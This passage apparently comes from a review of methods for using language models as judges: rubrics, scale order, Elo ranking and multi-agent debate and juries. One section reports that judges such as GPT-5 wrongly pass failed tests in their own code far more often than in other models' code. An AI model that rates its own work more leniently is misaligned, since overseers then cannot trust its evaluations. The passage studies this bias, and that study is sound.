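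*GenRubric* (2026) and *Rubricon* (2026) score the same answers with generated and expert rubrics and compare the rankings. This comparison treats the expert ranking as correct, so it would penalize a generated rubric that improved on the expert's.

### Separate calls and yes-or-no items

When a judge scores several criteria at once, its score on one may affect its scores on the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. To avoid this, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives judges one criterion at a time in its main tests.

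*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) had models score graduate essays on nine criteria. Agreement with human graders tended to be only slightly higher when the models scored each criterion in a separate call. Separate calls also cost more, since a pair of essays then needs 18.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found its highest agreement on essays given a single overall score. On another set, scored on six dimensions, the best weighted kappa was only 0.32. The two sets contained different essays, so the comparison doesn't show that overall scoring works better. Detailed guidelines in the prompt helped with overall scores, while short lists of keywords usually worked better for scores on separate dimensions.

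When a judge scores all the criteria in one call, their order also affects the scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu and colleagues rotated the order for six open-weight judges and found a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. A criterion's average score moved by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, depending on its position. Scoring each criterion in its own call avoids this problem.

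Yes-or-no items are easier to check than graded levels, but they produce more ties. Five equally weighted yes-or-no items allow only six different totals, while five criteria scored from 1 to 5 allow 21.

In the chatbot test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On the four graded criteria, which included helpfulness and naturalness, it matched 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. Yes-or-no items have fewer labels to choose from, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge, so these results don't show that yes-or-no items are more reliable. A fair test would use both formats to judge the same property.

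Yes-or-no items also make the judge decide whether a partly met requirement counts as met. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with people on 89% to 98% of the items that people marked as unmet, but on only 22% to 49% of those they marked as met. The paper suggests that the judges were stricter than people about partly met requirements. A judge that is equally strict with both answers may still rank them correctly, but it will have fewer passed items to tell them apart. An item that states how much is enough, such as "gives at least two examples", leaves less room for this disagreement.

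### A reference answer and graded examples

A reference answer can help more than a rubric. *RAVEL* (2026) removed each from the prompt of a judge that scored pieces of writing, then measured how often the judge's preferences matched people's. On one task, agreement was 92% with the full prompt and 72% without the rubric, and the paper reports that removing the reference lowered agreement by 36 points. On three other tasks, removing the rubric lowered it by 10 to 16 points.

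These results depend on a high-quality reference. If a question has several good answers, a judge may mark down one that takes a different approach from the reference.

Graded examples show the judge what different scores look like. Rao and Callison-Burch gave Gemini 3 Flash five such examples for grading chemistry answers, and its accuracy on 819 decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 wrong decisions but made 32 right ones wrong.

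In the chatbot test, removing the examples lowered exact agreement by 0.6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, and raised it by 2.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each setting ran only once, so differences this small could be noise. Changing the judge had a much larger effect. With the same default settings, agreement was 60% for Gemini, 51% for GPT and 19% for Llama.

### The order of the score levels

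A judge that picks a score from a list is answering a multiple-choice question, and the order of the choices can influence its answer. To measure this effect, Xu and colleagues showed their judges the same five score levels in ten orders: 1-2-3-4-5, 5-4-3-2-1 and the rotations of each, such as 2-3-4-5-1. They call this a balanced permutation because each score appears in each position twice.

A judge that scores only on content and always gives an answer a 4 will choose each position 20% of the time. If it chooses one position much more often than that, the order is affecting its scores.

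Averaging the ten scores also remedies the bias. A judge that always chose the last option would give every answer an average of 3, so its bias would no longer favor any answer. If a judge instead scores by content 80% of the time and chooses the last option otherwise, an answer that deserves a 5 averages 4.6 and one that deserves a 1 averages 1.4. The ranking is still correct, but the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

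The table shows how often each judge chose the first and last options on SummEval, and how often the top-ranked of four answers changed on three datasets.

| Judge | First option | Last option | Top answer changed, MT-Bench | Top answer changed, Vicuna-Bench | Top answer changed, SummEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 28.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 21.2% | 36.2% | 38.2% |
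| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 18.8% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 33.2% |

The direction of the position bias depends on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last option nearly three times as often as the first.

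Xu and colleagues conclude that reordering alone changed the top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. But they compared one fixed order, repeated ten times, with the average over ten orders. At temperature 0, a judge gives almost the same whole-number score each time it sees the same order, so several answers can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders produces fractions that break those ties. This may explain why the top answer changed so often for GPT-OSS-120B, even though it had almost no overall preference for a position. Comparing two fixed orders with each other would give a better estimate of the effect of order.

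Averaging over balanced orders improved the scores of some judges. Compared with repeating the fixed order, it significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by at most 0.08, and never significantly lowered it. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced set. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the gain from ten, and five gave 87%, while repeating the same order ten times gave only 8%. A few random orders are therefore enough for most users.

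Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Rewriting the list of levels as prose made the bias about 21% stronger, and showing a worked example at each end of the scale made it about a third weaker.

Position bias also varied with the number of levels on the scale. Five of the six judges showed the least bias with three or five levels, and most of them showed more with two or nine. The two-level version used two descriptions from the original scale, so this result may not apply to a checklist of yes-or-no items.

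The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels can also affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering while keeping each level's meaning, then converted the scores back and measured their agreement with scores from an ordinary run. The baseline was the agreement between two ordinary runs of the same judge, which ranged from 64% to 98%. The reversed scale did not exceed this baseline in any of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and every judge was affected to some degree. The effect was smallest on JudgeBench. Developers should therefore avoid scales on which a low number means a good answer, unless they have tested the judge on them.

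### Self-preference with checkable criteria

Rubrics could also reduce self-preference, since a judge's own preferences have little influence on a check such as whether a text contains commas. Pombal and colleagues tested this with 12 models from 2025 that both wrote and judged answers. They used two benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions like the one about commas, and from LiveCodeBench they took 177 programming problems and 5,685 tests.

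They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them. The measure of self-preference is

ratio = wrong-pass rate on the judge's own answers / average wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' answers

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A lenient judge can still score 1 if it is equally lenient with every model. Other models from the judge's family don't count as unrelated.

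Judges still favored their own code when the criteria were checkable. On LiveCodeBench, this bias was measured as the rate at which a judge wrongly passed failed tests in its own code, divided by the rate for other models' code. The ratio was significantly above 1 for 8 of the 12 judges. It was 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5. If GPT-5 wrongly passed 1% of the failed tests in other models' code, it would have passed about 20% of those in its own. It still made few errors overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

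The evidence from IFEval is much weaker. Eleven judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two, Gemma 3 27B at 1.08 and Qwen3 235B at 1.30. This may be partly because the IFEval checks are simpler. Looking for commas takes little reasoning, while predicting whether code will pass a test requires working out what the program does.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot, which could raise its ratio without favoritism. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the LiveCodeBench answers by how accurately the 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest. GPT-OSS-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, neither significantly above 1. Difficulty could therefore explain much of its overall ratio of 6.0, but probably not most of GPT-5's.

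These ratios still don't show that a judge recognizes its own work and favors it. A model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake when writing the code and when judging it, and so pass its own wrong answer without knowing who wrote it. Either way, the score is too high, so using a judge from another model family is a sensible precaution.

On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they used a rubric. Judging each criterion in a separate call produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria together. A majority vote by five judges from different model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4 points out of 100 relative to how it scored other models.

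### When direct comparison beats separate scoring

Direct comparison did better than separate scores in the study by Zheng and colleagues and in the study of legal answers. It may help because the judge orders the answers more accurately, or only because separate scores bunch together. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference.

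GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, read the abstracts of 232 papers. It gave each a score from 1 to 10 and separately chose the better of two papers in 1,160 comparisons. Elo, a rating system from chess, turned those choices into ratings. If papers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then the expected result for A and its new rating are

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R′_A = R_A + 32(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. When two papers have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with a gap of about 174 Elo points equal to a gap of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Huang and Zhou then rescaled the final ratings to run from 1 to 10.

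They compared both methods with the average scores of human reviewers and treated any paper below 6 as a rejection. "Moved cutoff" means they changed each method's cutoff so that the method rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did.

| Measure | Separate scores | Elo from comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with human scores, 232 papers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Low-scoring papers correctly rejected, cutoff of 6 | 4.3% | 66.4% |
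| Kappa, 232 papers, cutoff of 6 | 0.034 | 0.267 |
| Kappa, all 11,513 papers, cutoff of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Kappa, all 11,513 papers, moved cutoff | 0.112 | 0.079 |

Elo and separate scoring order the papers about equally well, but Elo looks far better with a cutoff of 6. When the judge scored papers separately, it gave 97% of them a score between 6 and 8, so it rejected almost none. Moving the cutoff put separate scoring ahead without changing any paper's rank. Elo's advantage therefore came from where it placed the scores, partly because its ratings were stretched to fill the scale.

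Separate scoring also used fewer calls than Elo on the full set of papers, at 3 per paper compared with 12.5. On the smaller set, Huang and Zhou gave both methods the same budget by averaging five separate scores per paper. This raised the rank correlation for separate scoring to 0.482, while Elo's remained 0.410.

The study may understate how well comparisons work. Elo updates ratings one result at a time, so the ratings depend on the order of the results. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the comparisons at once would avoid this. The judge was also weak. Its best rank correlation on the full set was 0.204, and neither method was as accurate as rejecting every paper. Moving the cutoff requires knowing the true rejection rate, which a user would have to estimate.

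The best method also varied with the model. Llama 3.3-70B did best with a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers that have similar records so far, but its correlation was only 0.140. GPT-OSS-120B did best when it scored five papers together, with a correlation of 0.338. Scoring in groups lets the judge compare papers while still giving each one a separate score.

For GPT-4o-mini, group scores matched human reviewers' scores slightly less well than separate scores did, but they predicted citations better. On 126 papers with citation data, the correlation with citations was 0.38 for group scoring, 0.31 for Elo and 0.24 for separate scores, compared with 0.57 for the human reviewers. Group scores still predicted citations after Huang and Zhou controlled for the human scores, so they seem to contain some information that the human scores don't. This result needs to be repeated because the sample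 was small and came from one conference.

Choosing between two answers to the same question requires no cutoff, so it doesn't matter whether both scores are too high, but ties still matter. When the judge scored papers separately, 87 of the 232 shared the highest score, so it could not have picked one winner among them. Direct comparison can break such ties, but so can averaging several separate scores for each answer. Ties may explain some of the six-point advantage that Zheng and colleagues found for direct comparison, since their figures count them.

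Direct comparison is therefore most useful when the answers are close and only their order matters. When ranking many answers, averaging several scores for each one may give a better result for the same money. Separate scoring is also safer when the judge or a related model wrote one of the answers, because self-preference was much stronger in direct comparisons.

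## Debate between judges compared with a single judge or a vote

Averaging several scores from one judge can give a better ranking than using a single score. A debate also calls a model several times, so a fair test compares it with independent votes that use the same number of calls.

One early design is *ChatEval* (2023), the discussion panel that Zeng and colleagues tested. On two benchmark tasks, the panel's judgments matched human judgments more closely than those of earlier methods did. Its members needed different personas, such as a critic or a member of the public, because giving them all the same role description could make the panel perform worse.

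### How D3 reaches a verdict

Harrasse and colleagues presented D3 at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. It imitates a courtroom. Advocates defend the answers, a judge scores their arguments, and a jury decides.

Suppose D3 is choosing between the two answers about red wine on wool. In the one-round version, three advocates for each answer write short defenses in parallel. An advocate for answer A might argue that it protects the wool, and an advocate for answer B that it covers more fabrics. A model merges each side's defenses into one. The judge then scores both sides from 1 to 20 on six criteria, including accuracy, depth and how well they address the opponent's points. Five jurors with different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a business owner, then read the whole record and score both answers. The majority decides, and the judge's scores break any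 tie. The jurors don't confer, but they all read the judge's scores, which may push them towards the same verdict.

In the multi-round version, each answer has one advocate, and the debate lasts up to five rounds. After each round, the judge scores the arguments and gives feedback, and the advocates revise their cases. The debate ends early if the gap between the scores stays stable or the text exceeds a token limit. One of the judge's prompts asks for feedback that leads to "more divergent scores in future rounds", so a widening gap may come from that instruction rather than from a real difference between the answers.

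Harrasse and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model, for every role and for the single judge. The table gives their results on MT-Bench.

| System | Agreement with people | Kappa | Tokens per comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 72.5% | 0.45 | 850 |
| ChatEval | 78.2% | 0.52 | 2,800 |
| D3, one round | 85.1% | 0.58 | 3,050 |
| D3, up to five rounds | 86.3% | 0.60 | 4,650 |

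By these counts, the one-round version uses 3.6 times as many tokens as the single judge and the multi-round version 5.5 times as many, although the text gives the second figure as 4.65. The one-round version makes 14 calls: six to advocates, two to merge their defenses, one to the judge and five to jurors. The calls average 218 tokens each, too few for each juror to read the question, both answers and the arguments. The counts therefore probably leave out much of the text that the models read, and the true ratios are probably higher.

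D3's reported kappa of 0.58 is also lower than its 85.1% accuracy suggests. If both labels are equally common, 85.1% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, while the single judge's 72.5% gives 0.45, as reported. Both reported kappas can be right only if chance agreement was about 50% for the single judge and 65% for D3 on the same questions.

Of 1,200 multi-round debates, 58% ended by round 2, and the mean was 2.71 rounds. Stopping early used 40% fewer tokens than running all five rounds. When the researchers made debates continue after the scores had stabilized, only 6% of the verdicts changed, mostly in cases that were close to ties. They don't report how many of those changes were improvements, so continuing could have raised or lowered accuracy by up to 6 points. By comparison, the multi-round version beat the one-round version by only 1.2 points.

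Harrasse and colleagues also state that early stopping maintained 92% accuracy, but in their main results D3 never exceeds 86.3% on any of three benchmarks, and they don't explain the difference. They also don't explain how the multi-round version could have improved on the one-round version in 28% of cases. The one-round version was wrong in only 14.9%, so many of those improvements can't have been corrected verdicts.

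### What produced D3's gain

To find out which parts of D3 mattered, Harrasse and colleagues varied the number of jurors in the one-round version and removed their personas.

| Jury | Agreement with people | Same verdict after an order swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

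Going from one juror to five added 8.8 points, and personas added another 3.8. The first row, with one juror, has the same accuracy and kappa as the single judge in the main results. Neither the main text nor the appendix makes clear whether that juror read a debate. If it did, the debate did not improve a single judge's accuracy. If the juror saw no debate, no row separates the effect of the arguments from that of having five votes.

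Voting could account for the whole gain. Five jurors who were each right 72.5% of the time and made independent errors would reach 86.8% by majority vote, without any debate. Copies of one model share many errors, so their vote would gain less, but it could still reach 81.3%.

The paper also reports that pairs of jurors with personas agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, which makes the personas' result harder to explain because it limits how much a vote can add. A vote improves on the average juror only when the jurors split, and it gains the most when they split three to two in favor of the right answer. In such a split, six of the ten pairs of jurors disagree. If pairs disagree 10.5% of the time, at most 17.5% of questions can split this way (0.105 / 0.6). The vote is right on all of those questions and the average juror on 60% of them, so voting can add at most 7 points overall (0.175 × 0.4).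 Jurors who average 74.8% could therefore reach at most 81.8% by voting, but the table shows 85.1%.

This calculation assumes two possible verdicts, as in the paper's data. One explanation is that the single juror judged without a debate and the five jurors read one. In that case, reading the arguments would have raised the average juror's accuracy by at least 3 points, which would be evidence for debate. But the researchers may also have measured agreement on different questions. Other figures in the paper conflict as well. They report 80.6% for D3 with personas on objective tasks and 80.9% on subjective ones, and no mix of the two can average 85.1%.

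A control that asks the single judge five times, once with each of the same five personas, and takes a vote would settle the matter. By the paper's count, this would use about 4,250 tokens, fewer than the multi-round version.

D3's gain over the single judge also fell from 12.6 points to 5.6 with a weaker model, Llama-3-70B. On 100 questions, the single judge scored 68.3%, ChatEval 73.1% and one-round D3 73.9%, so the gap between D3 and ChatEval was less than one question.

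### A better prompt for the single judge

D3's single judge may have been a weak baseline, even for a judge that uses one call. It has to assess how well each answer addresses the "opponent's points", although it has no debate to read. It also has to add up its own scores, which language models sometimes get wrong.

In *A test of the Single Advocate Multi-Round Evaluation (SAMRE) method*, Burleigh (2025) objected to the arithmetic and several other features of this prompt, which an early version of the multi-round system used. The paper on that version had reported gains of 6% to 8% over its baseline. Burleigh wrote a new prompt in which the judge discusses each criterion before scoring it from 0 to 10, and a program averages the scores.

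GPT-4o-mini then judged 500 pairs of MT-Bench conversations twice, once as a single judge with the new prompt and once in a debate of up to four rounds. Burleigh measured agreement with human votes using Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa. The single judge scored 0.364 and the debate 0.215. The debate also used far more computation, because each round took four calls and every debate ran for at least two rounds unless something failed.

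The code Burleigh printed casts doubt on the debate result. Its prompt tells both advocates to argue for Candidate A. The scoring step then uses the single judge's prompt, which doesn't include the advocates' arguments. If this is the code that ran, the debate couldn't have influenced the scores, and the test compared one score with an average of several scores from the same prompt. It isn't obvious why averaging would lower agreement by so much, so someone should repeat the test with corrected code.

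Burleigh's test also had no jury, the source of most of D3's measured gain, so it challenges the early system's baseline more than it challenges D3 as a whole. The 2026 paper still prints the single-judge prompt that Burleigh criticized and doesn't cite the re-test.

### Debate and voting with the same number of calls

Burleigh also suggested giving the single judge as many rounds as the debate and averaging its scores. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made a similar comparison with small language models that were answering reasoning questions rather than judging. Three agents that debated for three rounds beat one agent by 3.3 points on grade-school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on commonsense questions. But a vote among nine independent answers from one model did about as well as the debate on mathematics and general knowledge, and 2.3 points better on commonsense questions.

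Even with nine calls each, the debate used somewhat more compute than the vote, because later calls in a debate also have to process everything written earlier.

Debate did beat a majority vote in one test where both used the same number of calls. *MADIAVE* (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to infer attributes that the input implies but doesn't state. Two agents that debated for five rounds, using ten calls in total, were right 87.9% of the time. A majority vote over ten calls was right 86.7% of the time, and a single call was right 85.7% of the time. Debate therefore scored 1.2 points higher than the vote, which is about half of its 2.2-point gain over a single call.

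*SLMJury* (2026) compared small models judging through debate with small models judging alone. The best debate reached 87.0% accuracy. Qwen3-4B, the model used in that debate, scored 87.8% alone with the same token limit, and Phi-4, the best single judge, scored 89.55%.

Voting hardly helped there either. The best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above Phi-4 alone, because the strongest judges tended to make the same mistakes.

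A panel of different models can judge better than a single model. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models picked the best of a set of candidate solutions by consensus, without debating. They beat a single model acting as verifier on all seven benchmarks, although one difference was not statistically significant. The paper attributes the gain to the models' less correlated errors.

Debate may also benefit from using different models. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 64% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models. Corrections outnumbered harmful changes, but the debates still didn't beat the vote.

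### When one judge is strict and the other lenient

Giving judges different personas was essential in ChatEval and added a few points in D3, but it can also distort a panel's scores. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) paired a lenient judge with a strict one that was prompted to assume a text had flaws. The judges scored a text separately, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two.

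Six models from 2024 to 2026 scored 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries this way, from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The table gives averages across the six models. Error is the root mean square difference from the human score, which gives extra weight to large differences. Rank correlation measures how closely a method's ranking of the texts matched the human ranking.

| Method | Error, essays | Rank correlation, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, summaries |
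| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single judge | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| Two neutral judges, with discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges, with discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |

The single judge did best on all four measures, even though it made one call per text and each pair of judges made ten.

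The strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. When they scored the essays alone, the strict judge's average was 2.73 and the lenient judge's was 3.57, so an even compromise would have been 3.15. After discussion, their joint average was 2.90. The human average was 3.49.

Song and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the opposing roles, not from discussion. The errors in the table fit this, as they are much smaller when both judges are neutral. But being equally strict towards both answers doesn't change which one wins, so rank correlation matters more for pairwise verdicts. The strict judge alone ranked the essays almost as well as the neutral one did. After discussion, rank correlation on the essays fell by 0.053 for two neutral judges and by 0.080 for the strict and lenient pair, so discussion itself seems to account for much of the damage to the essay rankings.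 On the summaries, the neutral pair lost only 0.011.

The lenient judge's results when working alone also show why error and rank correlation should be considered separately. Its errors on the two tasks (0.58 and 0.50) were smaller than the neutral single judge's, but its rank correlations (0.478 and 0.417) were lower. Its higher scores were closer to the generous human averages but didn't help it tell better texts from worse ones.

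The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With the strict and lenient roles, GPT-4o-mini's rank correlation on the summaries fell from 0.481 to 0.296, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the average loss on that task. Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, did better on both measures and both tasks when two neutral copies discussed the text than when it worked alone.

Song and colleagues tried two changes to the strict and lenient design. When the judges saw each other's reasons but not scores, both the errors and the rankings got worse on average. When different models played the two roles, no pair had a smaller error than the best single judge.

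### Copies of one model reading the same evidence

Discussion can also help if a judge points out something that the others missed. Ji (2026) tested this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* on the task of deciding whether a text supports a claim, which has checkable labels. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert. They read the same text, each gave a verdict, read one another's arguments and gave a second verdict. A program combined the results.

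| Dataset | Task | Single GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.5 Chat panel | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VitaminC | Claims with subtle edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 |
| Composed | Four claims that must all hold | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 |
| RAGTruth | Answers based on retrieved documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 |
| WiCE | Claims from Wikipedia | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 |
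| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 |

The first two gains and the loss on SciFact are statistically reliable, and the other three differences are not. But none of the six measures the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge used different models. The gain on VitaminC could come entirely from the change of model. Ji names this as the study's main limitation.

Ji repeated the comparison on three datasets with a reasoning model as the single judge. The panel scored lower on all three, by 2.3 points on WiCE and RAGTruth and 1.3 on VitaminC. Those differences don't match the panel's scores in the table. On WiCE, for example, the reasoning model scored 73.4%, which is 7.5 points below the original panel. Either the panel also changed or one of the figures is wrong. If the new panel used the same reasoning model, these results would be the same-model comparison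 that the main table lacks, but the paper doesn't describe them that way.

The study's best evidence about discussion comes from a comparison within the panel, using the same model. On WiCE, the agents were right 83.6% of the time when they could read everything from the previous round and 78.8% when that history was hidden, so reading earlier arguments seems to have helped on this dataset. This doesn't show that a panel with discussion beats independent votes, because an agent that has to answer a second time without seeing the first round may do worse than one that answers only once.

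Most second-round arguments added little. Ji converted the arguments to vectors that represent their meaning and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round ones. The median distance was 0.07, where 0 means no difference. The balance between accepting and rejecting claims changed more. On VitaminC, the panel accepted 76% of the supported claims, compared with 58% for the single judge. On RAGTruth, the panel rejected more of the unsupported claims than the single judge did, but it also wrongly rejected more of the supported ones. Such a shift helps only if the single judge was making too many errors of the opposite kind.

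Assigning different roles made these copies only partly independent. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the domain expert's ranged from 0.67 to 0.93 across the six datasets. The skeptic was more independent on some datasets, and its errors had a correlation of 0.29 with the advocate's on WiCE. But the program allowed the skeptic's veto only after applying the majority verdict, so two agents that shared an error could outvote a skeptic that was right.

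Rewriting the role prompts didn't remove the shared errors. Ji had a model study the panel's failures and revise the prompts, then tested the original and seven alternatives on 120 new examples. The best alternative raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, but this gain isn't significant after correcting for seven comparisons. The seven examples it fixed were all ones the original panel had declined to decide. The panel got 49 of the 120 examples wrong under all eight versions.

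### Whether discussion amplifies length bias

If judges on a panel share a preference for long answers, reading one another's arguments could strengthen that preference. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this for length bias and three other biases, using four models from 2024 and early 2025. A judge scored two answers, a critic challenged its verdict, and the judge then kept or revised it. The judge and critic repeated this exchange for three rounds.

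To test for length bias, the researchers lengthened the second answer using a method that people had earlier judged to add little quality, then counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. In other tests, they swapped the answers, told the judge that most people preferred one of them, or had it reason through the question first. The table shows how much the share of unchanged verdicts fell after one round of debate, averaged over nine judge-critic pairs and two datasets.

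| Change to the prompt | Fall in unchanged verdicts | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer second answer | 8.4 points | 7.2 to 9.6 |
| Answers swapped | 9.4 points | 7.1 to 11.7 |
| Claim about what most people prefer | 4.4 points | 2.9 to 6.0 |
| Reasoning first | 11.1 points | 8.9 to 13.3 |

When given the longer answer, judges kept 74% of their verdicts before any debate and 66% after one round. This share fell in all nine pairings on both datasets, and two more rounds neither reversed the drop nor made it clearly worse. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies length bias.

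Their measure doesn't establish this, because it counts every changed verdict, including switches to the shorter answer. Debate may have made the judge less consistent from one run to the next. Suppose a judge reverses 10% of its verdicts when it judges the same pairs twice, and 20% when each judgment includes a debate. Its share of unchanged verdicts would fall by 10 points even if it had no preference about length. Such instability would also explain the similar falls for swapped answers and for reasoning first.

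The critic's instructions make that explanation more plausible. Ma and colleagues encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, and strengthened the instruction because smaller models tended to agree. A judge that is repeatedly challenged may change its verdict for reasons unrelated to length. Running the original debates twice would show how many verdicts change without any edit, and counting the switches towards the longer answer would show whether length was the cause.

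In a second design in the same study, several judges gave verdicts independently, and a "meta-judge" read them and either picked one or wrote its own. With two judges, this takes three calls, the same as one round of debate. Averaged over the four tests, the share of unchanged verdicts was about 2 points lower than for a single judge, compared with 8 points lower after one round of debate. With three or four judges, the share was statistically indistinguishable from a single judge's. This is a reason to prefer independent verdicts to this form of debate for the same number of calls, but the meta-judge also had no critic pressing it to disagree, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discussion.

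Ma and colleagues also tried a different critic, a modified version of Qwen1.5-32B whose verdicts don't depend on the order of the answers. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini kept 83% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped, compared with 79% when judging alone and 65% after debating a copy of itself. Compared with judging alone, Llama-3.3-70B gained less than a point on MT-Bench and lost 3.5 points on the other dataset. The researchers did not try a critic free of length bias.

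## How verdicts change from round to round, and when to stop

Few studies document verdicts that keep switching from round to round, although preventing this is the usual reason given for capping debate rounds. In the twelve-round debates described below, the agents nearly always ended up agreeing, sometimes on a wrong answer.

Extra rounds can fail in several ways, and a cap doesn't help equally with all of them.

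| Problem | Panel's verdicts over four rounds | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated switching | First, second, first, second | The panel keeps dropping a verdict and returning to it |
| Harmful reversal | First, second, second, second | The panel drops a correct verdict for good |
| Stalled repetition | First, first, first, first | Judges repeat their arguments and nothing changes |
| Drift | Any sequence | Judges argue about something other than the question |
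| Conformity | Any sequence that ends in agreement | Judges adopt their colleagues' verdict without a good reason |

When the verdict keeps switching, a cap on rounds makes the winner arbitrary. A cap prevents a harmful reversal only if it comes before the reversal, and it can also block a later correction. When the debate has stalled in repetition, a cap saves money without changing the verdict. Models can conform completely after a single round, and then a cap of three or five rounds comes too late.

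### Twelve rounds with three agents

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate 600 questions for twelve rounds. The agents answered the questions themselves instead of judging other models' answers. Every question had a fixed set of options or a numeric answer, so the researchers could detect any change of answer. In each round, every agent read the other two agents' previous responses and answered again. In a control condition, the agents reconsidered their own answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers.

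| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contested groups unanimous at the end, debating | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Contested groups unanimous at the end, working alone | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |
| Groups with any change after turn 1, debating | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Groups with any change after turn 1, working alone | 20% | 86% | 33% |

A group is contested if its opening answers weren't unanimous. The first two rows cover only contested groups, while the last two cover all 600 questions.

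Only 1% to 6% of the contested groups were still split at the end, so few groups had agents that kept swapping answers with one another. A group could also oscillate by changing its answer together, but few agents were still revising by round twelve. The researchers didn't count switches back and forth, so some groups may have switched several times before settling.

The last two rows suggest that debate made answers more stable. With Llama, at least one agent changed its answer after the first turn in 86% of groups whose agents worked alone, but in only 30% of groups that debated. Batra and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, so much of the switching among agents working alone may have been random. Someone who saw only the debates could easily attribute a switch to the arguments when it would have happened without them.

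### Agreement on the wrong answer

Batra and colleagues also ran three-round debates on a larger set of questions, and the agents usually adopted whichever answer was already ahead. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups both ended unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time. When the agents did not communicate, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

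In these debates, most groups that began split two to one and ended unanimously wrong had started with a majority for that wrong answer. This was true of 76% of Qwen's groups, 80% of Llama's and 84% of Gemma's. Harmful reversals, in which a correct majority is overturned, can therefore account for at most 24%, 20% and 16% of these failures, respectively.

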